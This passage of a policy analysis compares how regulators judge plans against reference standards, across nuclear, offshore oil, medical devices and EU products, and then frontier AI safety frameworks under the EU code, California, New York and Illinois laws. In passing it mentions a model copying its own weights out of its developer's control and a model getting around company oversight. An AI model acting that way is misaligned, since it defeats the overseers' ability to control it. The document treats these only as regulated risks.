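Every plant conformed in the narrow sense of having the document, but implementation was patchy. Nobody could judge adequacy from these results, because no US plant had needed the guidelines. The plants weren't breaking any rule, because the programme was voluntary. An NRC task force on Fukushima blamed the inconsistency on this and recommended making the programme compulsory, but the Commission decided against that in 2015.

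### Why organisations write plans they don't follow

Sociologists have proposed several explanations, and none of them requires anyone to have lied.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for some of the plans that organisations write for disasters they have little or no experience of. The organisation still has to persuade the public and its regulator that it could cope, so its plan treats the disaster as a bigger version of something familiar. Such a plan is useful mainly as reassurance. Clarke's examples, published a decade before the Deepwater Horizon spill, include oil spill plans.

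His account fits the Gulf plans closely. The industry had plenty of experience with oil on the surface but almost none with stopping a blowout in deep water, and that was where the plans had the least substance. Bart Stupak, another member of the committee, noted that ExxonMobil's plan had a 40-page appendix on the media, including 13 prewritten press releases, and nine pages on removing oil. Page counts are a crude measure, since a company can draft a press release in advance more easily than it can plan for a particular spill. Still, one would expect this contrast if the plan was partly for show.

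Lack of experience explains Davis-Besse much less well, because the NRC and the industry already had experience with boric acid. The NRC's *Primary System Leakage and Boric Acid Corrosion Operating Experience* lists 17 notices it sent to the industry between 1980 and early 2002. Two of them, from 1987, described boric acid on reactor heads at other plants, including more than 500 pounds of crystals on one head in Florida.

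In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argues that auditors often can't observe the work they are responsible for checking, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations then get good at producing whatever that kind of audit needs. The auditors who rated the Davis-Besse programme around 1990 checked the system in roughly this way. They could give a fair opinion of a document without anyone inspecting the reactor head.

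One qualification to Power's argument is that an auditor could have discovered the problem from records alone, by asking for records of the work instead of records of the programme. The plant's own files contained the 1996 engineer's note and the videotapes.

A third line of research concerns symbolic compliance. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep them separate from daily work. Lauren Edelman (1992) applied a similar idea to US employers, who responded to vague civil rights laws by creating visible offices and policies that did not necessarily change how they treated people. The severe accident guidelines look a bit like this, because any plant could show a visitor the binder but far fewer plants practised using the guidelines.

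People are also busy and drop tasks that nobody checks, which may account for more than any of these other explanations. The Davis-Besse task force described overstretched engineers and a habit of treating symptoms to avoid interrupting production. The steel that needed cleaning there was hot, radioactive and hard to reach, which was reason enough for a manager to put off the job.

### The objection that these cases were chosen because they failed

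Two of the three cases are famous because something went badly wrong, and Congress doesn't hold hearings about plans that work. These cases can show that an accepted plan may be worthless, but not how often that happens.

Some of the wider evidence is encouraging. The Coast Guard wrote in its review of the spill that the national response system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 oil spills a year since Congress created it in 1990. After Davis-Besse, the NRC checked a sample of its other letters and bulletins to licensees and found them "generally effective". When it asked other plants about their reactor heads in 2002, the results were much better, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

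These facts are weaker evidence than they might seem. The 1,500 spills were mostly routine, and on Clarke's argument, plans for routine spills should be good because people have had practice with them. The reassuring replies in 2002 came from the licensees themselves, and the NRC had relied too heavily on a licensee's account a few months earlier. Still, dozens of similar plants had only one badly corroded head among them, which is evidence that most programmes worked at least tolerably.

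The Fukushima inspections partly answer the objection, because the NRC inspected every plant and not only those in trouble. All the plants had the guidelines, but roughly four in ten did not exercise them. That rate is probably worse than it would be for a binding plan under regular inspection, because the programme was voluntary and the agency had left it alone for years.

Surgery provides better evidence on whether written standards improve outcomes. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The effect was large, but the study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, so other improvements could explain part of the change.

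Ontario made hospitals report publicly whether they used surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, yet the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The two studies are compatible. In the first, researchers helped local teams introduce the checklist and collected data on how the teams worked, while in the second, a hospital could comply by ticking the boxes. A good written standard can probably save lives when people use it, but reports of compliance are weak evidence that they do.

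### How much a matching plan tells a regulator

In an invented example, a regulator oversees 1,000 operators. In 700 of them practice is sound, meaning that staff actually control the risk, and in the other 300 it is not. The regulator can't tell which is which, so before it looks at any evidence, its probability that a given operator's practice is sound is 0.70.

Every operator submits a plan. The template is easy to copy, so 99% of sound operators and 95% of unsound ones have plans that conform to it. The regulator also has an inspection that 90% of sound operators and 30% of unsound ones would pass.

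| Invented example | Sound operators (700) | Unsound operators (300) | Probability that an operator who passes is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a conforming plan | 693 | 285 | 693 / 978, or about 0.71 |
| Passes the inspection | 630 | 90 | 630 / 720, or about 0.88 |

After reading 1,000 plans, the regulator has moved from 0.70 to 0.71 on the operators whose plans conform. The inspection gets it to 0.88.

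Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When an operator passes a test, the rule multiplies the odds that the operator is sound by the ratio of the pass rate for sound operators to the pass rate for unsound ones. Those odds start at 7 to 3. For the plan, the ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04, so the odds hardly change. For the inspection, it is 0.90 divided by 0.30, or 3, so the odds rise to 7 to 1.

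This calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the template. Even if every operator who followed the template would be safe, an unsound operator could still copy it in an afternoon without doing the years of work needed to follow it. If every operator copies the template, the regulator can learn almost nothing from their plans about who follows it.

The regulator learns more from the few operators who fail to submit a conforming plan. In the example there are 22 of them, 7 sound and 15 unsound, so the probability that one of them is sound drops to about 0.32. This supports the usual practice of concentrating on deviations. It also means that the review can catch an operator who copies the reference standard carelessly, but not one who copies it accurately and then doesn't carry out the plan.

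If operators had to write their plans from scratch, regulators would probably learn more from them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of sound operators and 40% of unsound ones could write an acceptable plan unaided. An acceptable plan would then raise the probability that an operator is sound to about 0.82. A regulator that publishes a template loses most of that information.

Publishing a template may still be right, because a weak operator can learn from it what to do. If that made 100 of the 300 unsound operators sound, the probability that an operator was sound would be 0.80 before the regulator read any plans. Safety would have improved, even though the plans would be nearly useless for telling sound operators from unsound ones. The regulator would count this benefit twice if it also treated a copied plan as proof that the operator had learned from the template.

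An inspection can lose its value in the same way. The NRC rated all ten plants in its boric acid audit at least "satisfactory", and one of them later lost more than six inches of steel to corrosion. If every plant passes a test, whether at a desk or on site, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the regulator learns nothing from it about which plants are safe.

A regulator learns much more from evidence that an unsound operator would struggle to produce than from a plan that matches the standard. At Davis-Besse, this evidence could have been the videotapes of the reactor head. In the Gulf, the MMS could have asked BP for the results of a trial in which somebody stopped a flow of oil in deep water, which BP would not have been able to provide.

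## Other regulators: safety cases, recognized standards and presumption of conformity

British nuclear operators have to write an argument that their own plant is safe, which is harder to copy than a plan based on a template. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union instead let companies rely heavily on published standards. All three systems use reference standards, but they differ over who has to justify a departure from one.

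### The safety case for a British reactor

An operator needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a reactor in Great Britain. Condition 23 of the standard licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe at its present stage of life. The law behind the condition sets a mandatory goal of reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Operators must add a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

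ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide it issued to its inspectors in June 2026, divides a safety case's reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the fuel will contain its radioactive material during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The evidence could include calculations, test results and operating history, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. ONR doesn't prescribe a format, and it tells inspectors not to insist on one.

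The safety case develops along with the plant. At the early design stage, it mostly describes what the designer intends. Before operation begins, the operator has to show that the plant as built meets the safety criteria. ONR can hold a project at particular stages until it is confident enough to let work continue.

Inspectors compare the case with ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and the technical guides beneath them. The June guide cites ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020. ONR's consultation on a replacement, *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), closed on September 18, and ONR plans to publish the final text in December.

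ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026, consultation draft) describes its principles as "a reference set" from which each inspector picks the ones that apply. Inspectors should look for an overall balance of safety rather than check that the operator rigidly satisfies every principle. An operator can take a different approach if it shows that the result is equally safe.

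The NRC also makes applicants justify differences from its template, but it can accept text simply because the text matches the template. Agreement with ONR's principles is useful evidence, but the operator still has to show that the risks at its own site are as low as reasonably practicable.

The comparison also continues after approval. A British operator normally has to review its safety case at least every ten years, including how far the plant meets current standards. The operator has to record the shortfalls and plan improvements. US licensees, by contrast, can usually keep using an old version of a guide.

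### The Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a talk given to a nuclear industry conference. Charles Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, had led the independent review of the accident, published in 2009.

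BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, wrote the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to passages from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that if the company had prepared it carefully, it would have found the fire risk and the crew would not have died.

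Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's explanation of how so much work missed the main danger. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the job became a "tick-box" exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards it had identified open and about 30% unclassified. The ministry accepted the finished work with little challenge, according to *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a page by the safety consultancy Human Factors 101.

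Hardly anyone who flew or repaired the Nimrod could have corrected its safety case. Operators at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's base, didn't know it existed, and the only place to read all of it was one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

ONR's 2026 guide reprints the Haddon-Cave review's list of common faults in safety cases. Some are faults of writing, such as excessive length and obscure language. Others are closer to the problem with copied plans: consultants who have never seen the equipment write the safety case, the owner wants it only for compliance, and auditors check the process instead of the substance. Haddon-Cave describes one form of the problem as "no more than a secretarial exercise", and secretaries in some consultancies had prepared the documents.

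A safety case is therefore harder to copy than a plan, but faking one isn't as hard as one might hope. If an owner can pay someone who hasn't examined an aircraft to write a convincing safety case for it, the document is weak evidence that the owner understands the aircraft.

The Nimrod case isn't a fair test of ONR's system, though. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, bought the safety case and accepted it, so approval didn't depend on an outside regulator with the power to ground the fleet.

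### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Haddon-Cave mostly criticized badly done safety cases, but Leveson thought the task itself encourages confirmation bias. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence that way.

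If a valve has worked 200 times, an engineer writing a safety case could cite those successes. An engineer trying to find a way for it to fail might ask whether anyone had ever tested it at low temperature. Both could be honest and competent and still gather different facts. To counter this, Leveson proposed that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was very little empirical research on whether safety cases make systems safer.

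The usual reply is that a good safety case already does this. Tim Kelly of the University of York, a leading developer of safety case methods, warned about most of the same problems. ONR reprints his list of seven "traps" alongside Haddon-Cave's. He called the belief that the aim is to produce a document "the biggest bear-trap". He also wrote that a safety case needs both someone skilled at building it and someone skilled at attacking its assumptions, and that the second person is too often missing.

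Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start with the danger. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, including John Goodenough, went further and developed a method in which the author lists reasons to doubt each claim and tries to eliminate them. Under this method, ten more successes for the valve do not strengthen the case if the doubt about low temperatures remains.

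ONR has put some of this into its guide, which says that a safety case should identify its own weak points. Inspectors should be suspicious of a "good news culture" in which authors explain difficulties away, and should watch for operators who use a calculated probability to justify doing nothing.

These replies show that safety cases don't have to suffer from confirmation bias, but not whether they usually do. ONR's recent statements are not very reassuring. When ONR issued the new guide, it said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". The industry had already read the Nimrod Review, which came out 17 years earlier.

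Leveson's complaint about missing evidence is also hard to answer, but it applies to every method in this comparison, because nobody has randomly assigned some reactors to safety cases and others to templates. Supporters of safety cases often point to Britain's offshore oil industry, which adopted them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the industry's equipment and regulator also changed in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases contributed to any improvement in safety.

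Artificial intelligence may soon make it much easier to produce a long and plausible safety case. ONR now expects operators to disclose where they used it to draft the text, build the argument or do the analysis, and to check the results themselves.

### When guidance turns into a requirement

British operators have a further problem: ONR's principles are optional, yet operators often treat them as rules.

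Inspectors from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation look for "relevant good practice", meaning established ways of controlling a risk. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister, operators and designers see this as a list of what the regulator expects and follow it directly, because that looks like the easiest route to approval. Some of them mistakenly call it "regulatory good practice", which Fingleton took as a sign of this view.

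His clearest example is a number. British safety policy treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as "broadly acceptable" for a member of the public. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that each sievert of dose adds a 5% chance of a fatal cancer. Dividing the accepted risk by the risk per sievert gives the matching dose:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

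ONR uses a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year to tell inspectors when to stop pressing for improvements. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton argued that operators and regulators treat the 0.02 figure as a target, and that this adds cost for no meaningful gain in safety.

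Regulators can also tighten the figures without new evidence of danger. When they revised the principles in 2006, they lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although their estimates of the risk had changed little.

Fingleton's job was to speed up nuclear construction. He did not cite individual consultation responses, so readers can't check how common the problem is. But the incentive he described is plausible, and it also leads US licensees to copy.

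He recommended that the government define tolerable risk itself and direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. That would give operators something close to a presumption of conformity. Progress has been slow. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR has published a policy stressing that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law doesn't prescribe it. The UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* gives the end of 2027 as the date for finishing all the reforms.

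### Recognized standards for US medical devices

A company that wants to sell a moderately risky medical device usually has to show the FDA that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, which normally takes a good deal of test data. Since 1997, section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the company replace some of that data with a signed declaration of conformity, which certifies that the device meets a standard the FDA has recognized.

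The FDA chooses these standards from the work of organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and lists them in a public database. It can recognize all or part of a standard, much as the NRC endorsed most of NEI's template. It can also withdraw recognition if a standard is no longer suitable.

The law lets the FDA reject a company's declaration on two grounds: the company's data don't show conformity, or the standard doesn't apply to the device. Falsifying a declaration is illegal, and the FDA can ask for the data at any time. The company must keep the data for at least two years, or for the expected life of the device if that is longer.

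How much evidence a declaration can replace depends on the kind of standard. If a standard includes a test and a pass mark, such as a limit on the electric current that may leak into a patient, the FDA can learn most of what it needs to know from the declaration. If the standard describes a test but no pass mark, the reviewer needs to see the results and the company's reasons for thinking they are good enough. A standard for managing risk mostly describes a process, so a company could follow it and still accept a risk that the FDA would not.

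A company that departs from a recognized standard can't certify that it conforms on that point, but it can still submit an application. It can use the rest of the standard, or ignore the standard and rely on other evidence. Either way, it has to explain what it did and supply the supporting data. The FDA's 2018 guidance on consensus standards calls this "general use".

The FDA still examines everything the standard doesn't cover. Reviewers look at the intended use, the instructions, any new features and, for some devices, clinical results. They must also judge whether the whole device is as safe and effective as the one the company compares it with.

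Comparison with standards is weakest for hazards that no standard covers. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's veins, are an example. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them. Some pumps occasionally registered one press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who entered 10 could have set a rate of 100. A pump with this fault could still pass every electrical safety test.

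In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case. The FDA usually relies on standards, but for this troublesome product it also wanted an argument that the particular device was safe.

In some areas the FDA has instead made a standard compulsory. Since February 2, 2026, its rule on how companies manage the quality of their devices has incorporated ISO 13485. FDA inspectors still visit factories, and a private certificate of conformity doesn't exempt a company from inspection.

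### Harmonized standards in the European Union

The EU gives standards more legal weight than the FDA does. Its product laws set out "essential requirements" in general terms. Toys for children under three, for example, must not have parts that a child could choke on. The European Commission then asks one of three European standards bodies to work out the details, and experts, many from industry, draft the text.

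For small parts, the standard describes a cylinder about the size of a young child's throat. If a part fits entirely inside it, the toy fails. A manufacturer can check this in a few seconds, but could hardly check a toy against the wording of the law that quickly.

A finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission assesses it and publishes its reference in the EU's *Official Journal*. Products that comply with the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, uses the same mechanism.

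The presumption covers only those requirements. Passing the cylinder test does not show that a toy's paint is safe, so the paint needs separate evidence. The Commission can also publish a reference to a standard with a restriction that excludes a clause it considers too weak.

Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't use it has to prove in some other way that its product meets the law. If the manufacturer does use it, an authority that doubts the product complies has to find the evidence against it. EU product law also covers products that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. National authorities can order the company to fix or withdraw them, so conformity doesn't settle whether a product is adequately safe.

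For many products, the manufacturer assembles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark without submitting anything to an authority before selling. An authority may ask for the file later. Riskier products, including most implants, first need approval from a "notified body", usually a private company that a member state has authorised to do these checks.

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. After consulting a committee of member states, the Commission decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. More routinely, when a standards body revises a standard, the Commission lists the new version and sets a date on which the old one stops giving a presumption of conformity. Manufacturers who want to keep the presumption for new products have to use the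 new version from that date.

In 2016, in a dispute over building stone in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that it can interpret harmonized standards because they form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission should have given two non-profit groups free access to four standards, three of them on toys. Until then, people often had to pay to read standards that had legal effects for them.

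The system works only if the standards exist. The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply on May 26, 2021, but the Commission published the first five references to standards under it only that July. For most requirements, manufacturers had to make their own case to a notified body. The Commission can fill such gaps by writing "common specifications". For medical devices, a manufacturer must follow these unless it can justify an alternative that is at least as safe.

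A good standard also doesn't help if the evidence of conformity is false. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved documents. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality system for years without detecting the fraud, which French government inspectors uncovered in 2010. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act on warning signs. The Medical Device Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

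### The four methods compared

Speed is the hardest quality to compare because the regulators review very different things. The NRC took a year to approve the Palisades cyber security plan. British regulators now aim to assess a whole reactor design in two years, according to LNB News' *ONR, EA and NRW streamline new reactor approvals* (2026), and plan to draw on assessments by regulators abroad. The FDA aims to decide most applications for moderately risky devices within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

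The other columns differ more clearly. The more credit a method gives companies for conforming to a standard, the more it depends on a good standard already existing, which is least likely for new designs. Safety cases depend least on such a standard, but the designer of a truly new reactor still has less operating experience to offer as evidence than a designer who copies an old one.

| Method | Burden of proof | Speed | Room for new designs | Dependence on a mature standard |
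|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC comparison with a template | The licensee justifies differences; text that agrees with the template needs little further argument | Quick for each plan once the template exists | Limited: the rule allows other methods, but licensees have little reason to try them | High |
| UK safety case | The operator argues that its own plant is safe, whether or not it follows ONR's principles | Slow | Wide in principle, narrower where operators treat guidance as rules | Lowest of the four, though inspectors still look for established good practice |
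| FDA recognized standards | The company certifies conformity, and supplies data where it departs from the standard or the standard has gaps | Quick for the parts a declaration covers | Fair: the company can submit other evidence | High for the shortcut, low for the right to apply |
| EU harmonized standards | An authority must rebut the presumption; a company that doesn't use the standard must prove conformity itself | No wait for many products, but new standards can take years | Fair in law, but costly where a notified body has no standard to work from | Highest |

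## The standards AI developers' safety frameworks are measured against

An AI developer writing a safety framework can now compare it with several published documents, but no EU or US state law requires a regulator to approve the framework before the developer releases a model. The most detailed standard is a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed shorter laws, and companies and researchers have written their own reference documents.

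### Three ways to comply with the AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" in the EU. These are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 55*. "Adequate" is as vague as the NRC's "high assurance".

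Under Article 55(2) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a company can show that it complies in one of three ways:

- follow an approved code of practice, until the EU publishes a harmonized standard
- follow a harmonized standard, which gives a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers
- demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses

The harmonized standard does not seem to have been written yet. Since 2023 the European standards bodies have been working on standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but that work doesn't cover the systemic-risk duties. In September 2026 the Commission was still directing developers to the code.

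Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. By contrast, every credited contributor to the nuclear industry's template worked for a power company or its trade association.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Their confirmation resembles the NRC's endorsement of a template. It is weaker than a presumption of conformity because, according to the code itself, following the code isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance".

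By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to few of the other signatories, since most don't make models advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

Meta isn't on the list, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, they have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are good enough, much as a nuclear licensee may reject the template but then has more to explain.

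### What the code requires in a framework

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments, and the first is to write, carry out and update a framework. The framework must describe:

- the points during a model's development at which the company will run lighter tests, and why it chose them
- "risk tiers", which the company defines mainly by what a model can do and must be able to measure
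- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
- who is responsible for managing the risks
- how it will update the framework

The company can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, for example in case the model can do more than its tests showed.

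But each company decides where to set its tiers. Suppose one developer requires its strongest safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, while another waits until a model can help an expert design a new one. Both tiers could be measurable, and both frameworks could contain everything on the list, yet the second developer might release a model that the first would hold back. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, couldn't find this problem just by checking that each framework contains every item. It could still challenge the second developer's reasons, because the code requires each developer to justify its tiers.

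The firmest numbers in the chapter are deadlines for filing documents and reports, and it sets no comparable number for how much risk is acceptable. A company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of adopting it. It has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control.

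The drafters often used the phrases "state of the art" and "appropriate" instead of numbers. They defined best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. The standard therefore depends partly on what the companies already do, and if they all tested for a danger badly, the accepted method could be bad too.

The code separates how good a plan is from how well people follow it. At least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, a company must assess its "framework adequacy", or whether the measures suit the risks, and its "framework adherence", including every instance in which it didn't follow the framework and why. The company does this assessment itself, which is a weakness, but the NRC's 2010 checklist had no column for either question.

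### The model report

A framework covers all of a company's advanced models. Before putting a particular model on the market, the company must also write a model report, which is closer to a British safety case than to a nuclear plant's plan. In the report, the company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

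As evidence, the company also has to describe each relevant test, how it scored the results, and how hard it tried to get the model to show its full abilities. It must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the AI Office asks. A reader of those samples might notice that a model failed a chemistry test only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the low score is a poor measure of its knowledge of chemistry. This would be very hard to see from the score alone, and a framework copied from another company wouldn't contain it.

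The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the company releases the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The code doesn't require companies to wait for approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can investigate and fine them afterwards.

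The chapter has a rule for deviations only for the security measures against model theft, which are listed in an appendix. A company that departs from one of these measures must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in the model report. The nuclear template has a similar rule for alternative controls. For safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, the code gives eight examples and requires only that the company's choices be appropriate. Because these are only examples, a reviewer can't mark a different choice as a deviation.

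A company can also compare a new model with a reference model. If it can justify treating the new model as "similarly safe or safer", it is excused from some duties, such as publishing a summary of the model report. The FDA uses a similar idea when it compares a new medical device with one already on the market. Comparing models will be least useful for the most capable ones, which may have no safe predecessor with the same abilities.

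### California's ten subjects

California's Senate Bill 53, signed on September 29, 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

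AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects that a framework must address. Several overlap with the EU code, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. The list also includes outside assessments and the risks from a developer's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

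The first thing a framework must describe is how the developer "approaches" incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or say how much of one a developer has to adopt. On a literal reading, a developer could comply by explaining that it considered the available standards and used very little from them.

A developer looking for a reference standard would probably start with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, whose catalogue the NRC used for its cyber security controls, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both mostly describe how an organisation should run its risk management. Neither would help much in deciding how good at virology a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards.

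Nobody in the state government approves the framework. The developer publishes it and must comply with it, so its own promises become a large part of the standard, and a developer that promises less has less to violate. It can also weaken those promises later without approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A US nuclear licensee, by contrast, needs the NRC's approval before it makes its cyber security plan less effective.

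California can recognize another standard, but only for reporting incidents. If the state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal reporting rule as at least substantially equivalent, a developer can follow that rule instead.

California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, although they can redact trade secrets and security details. Under the EU code, the AI Office sees the whole document, but the company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

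### New York, Illinois and two more California laws

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version "closely tracks" California's law, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same ten subjects but changes the wording slightly. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. A sentence such as "we take account of relevant international standards" might pass in California, but it would be hard to call it a detailed account of how a company handles those standards. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within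 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

The larger difference may come later, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial regulator (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office doesn't have to approve frameworks, but if it used that authority to explain what "in detail" means, developers would have something like a regulatory guide to follow.

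The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of those laws requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later.

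Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must evaluate "substantial compliance with the Act" and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. Such an audit can establish that a company does what it promised, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the promises were strong enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get a clean report.

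Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was introduced in February. It would have protected a developer from liability for certain severe harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements would have counted as having met those publication duties. Illinois would in effect have used the EU's requirements as a reference standard, and a developer could have used the same work in both places.

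In September 2026 California also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which began as bills about the people who check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state. The certification in the original SB 813 would have come closer to approval than anything in SB 53, because the developer would have had to satisfy an outside body.

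| Law or code | What the framework is compared with | Approval before release? | Who sees the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The contents listed in the code, at the "state of the art" | No | The AI Office sees all of it; the public may get a summary |
| California SB 53 | Ten subjects, and the developer's own promises | No | The public, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same ten subjects, "in detail" | No, though a state office can make rules | The public, with redactions |
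| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Duties modelled largely on the other two states' laws | No, but an auditor checks compliance every year from 2028 | The public, which also gets a redacted audit report |

### Federal attempts to override the states

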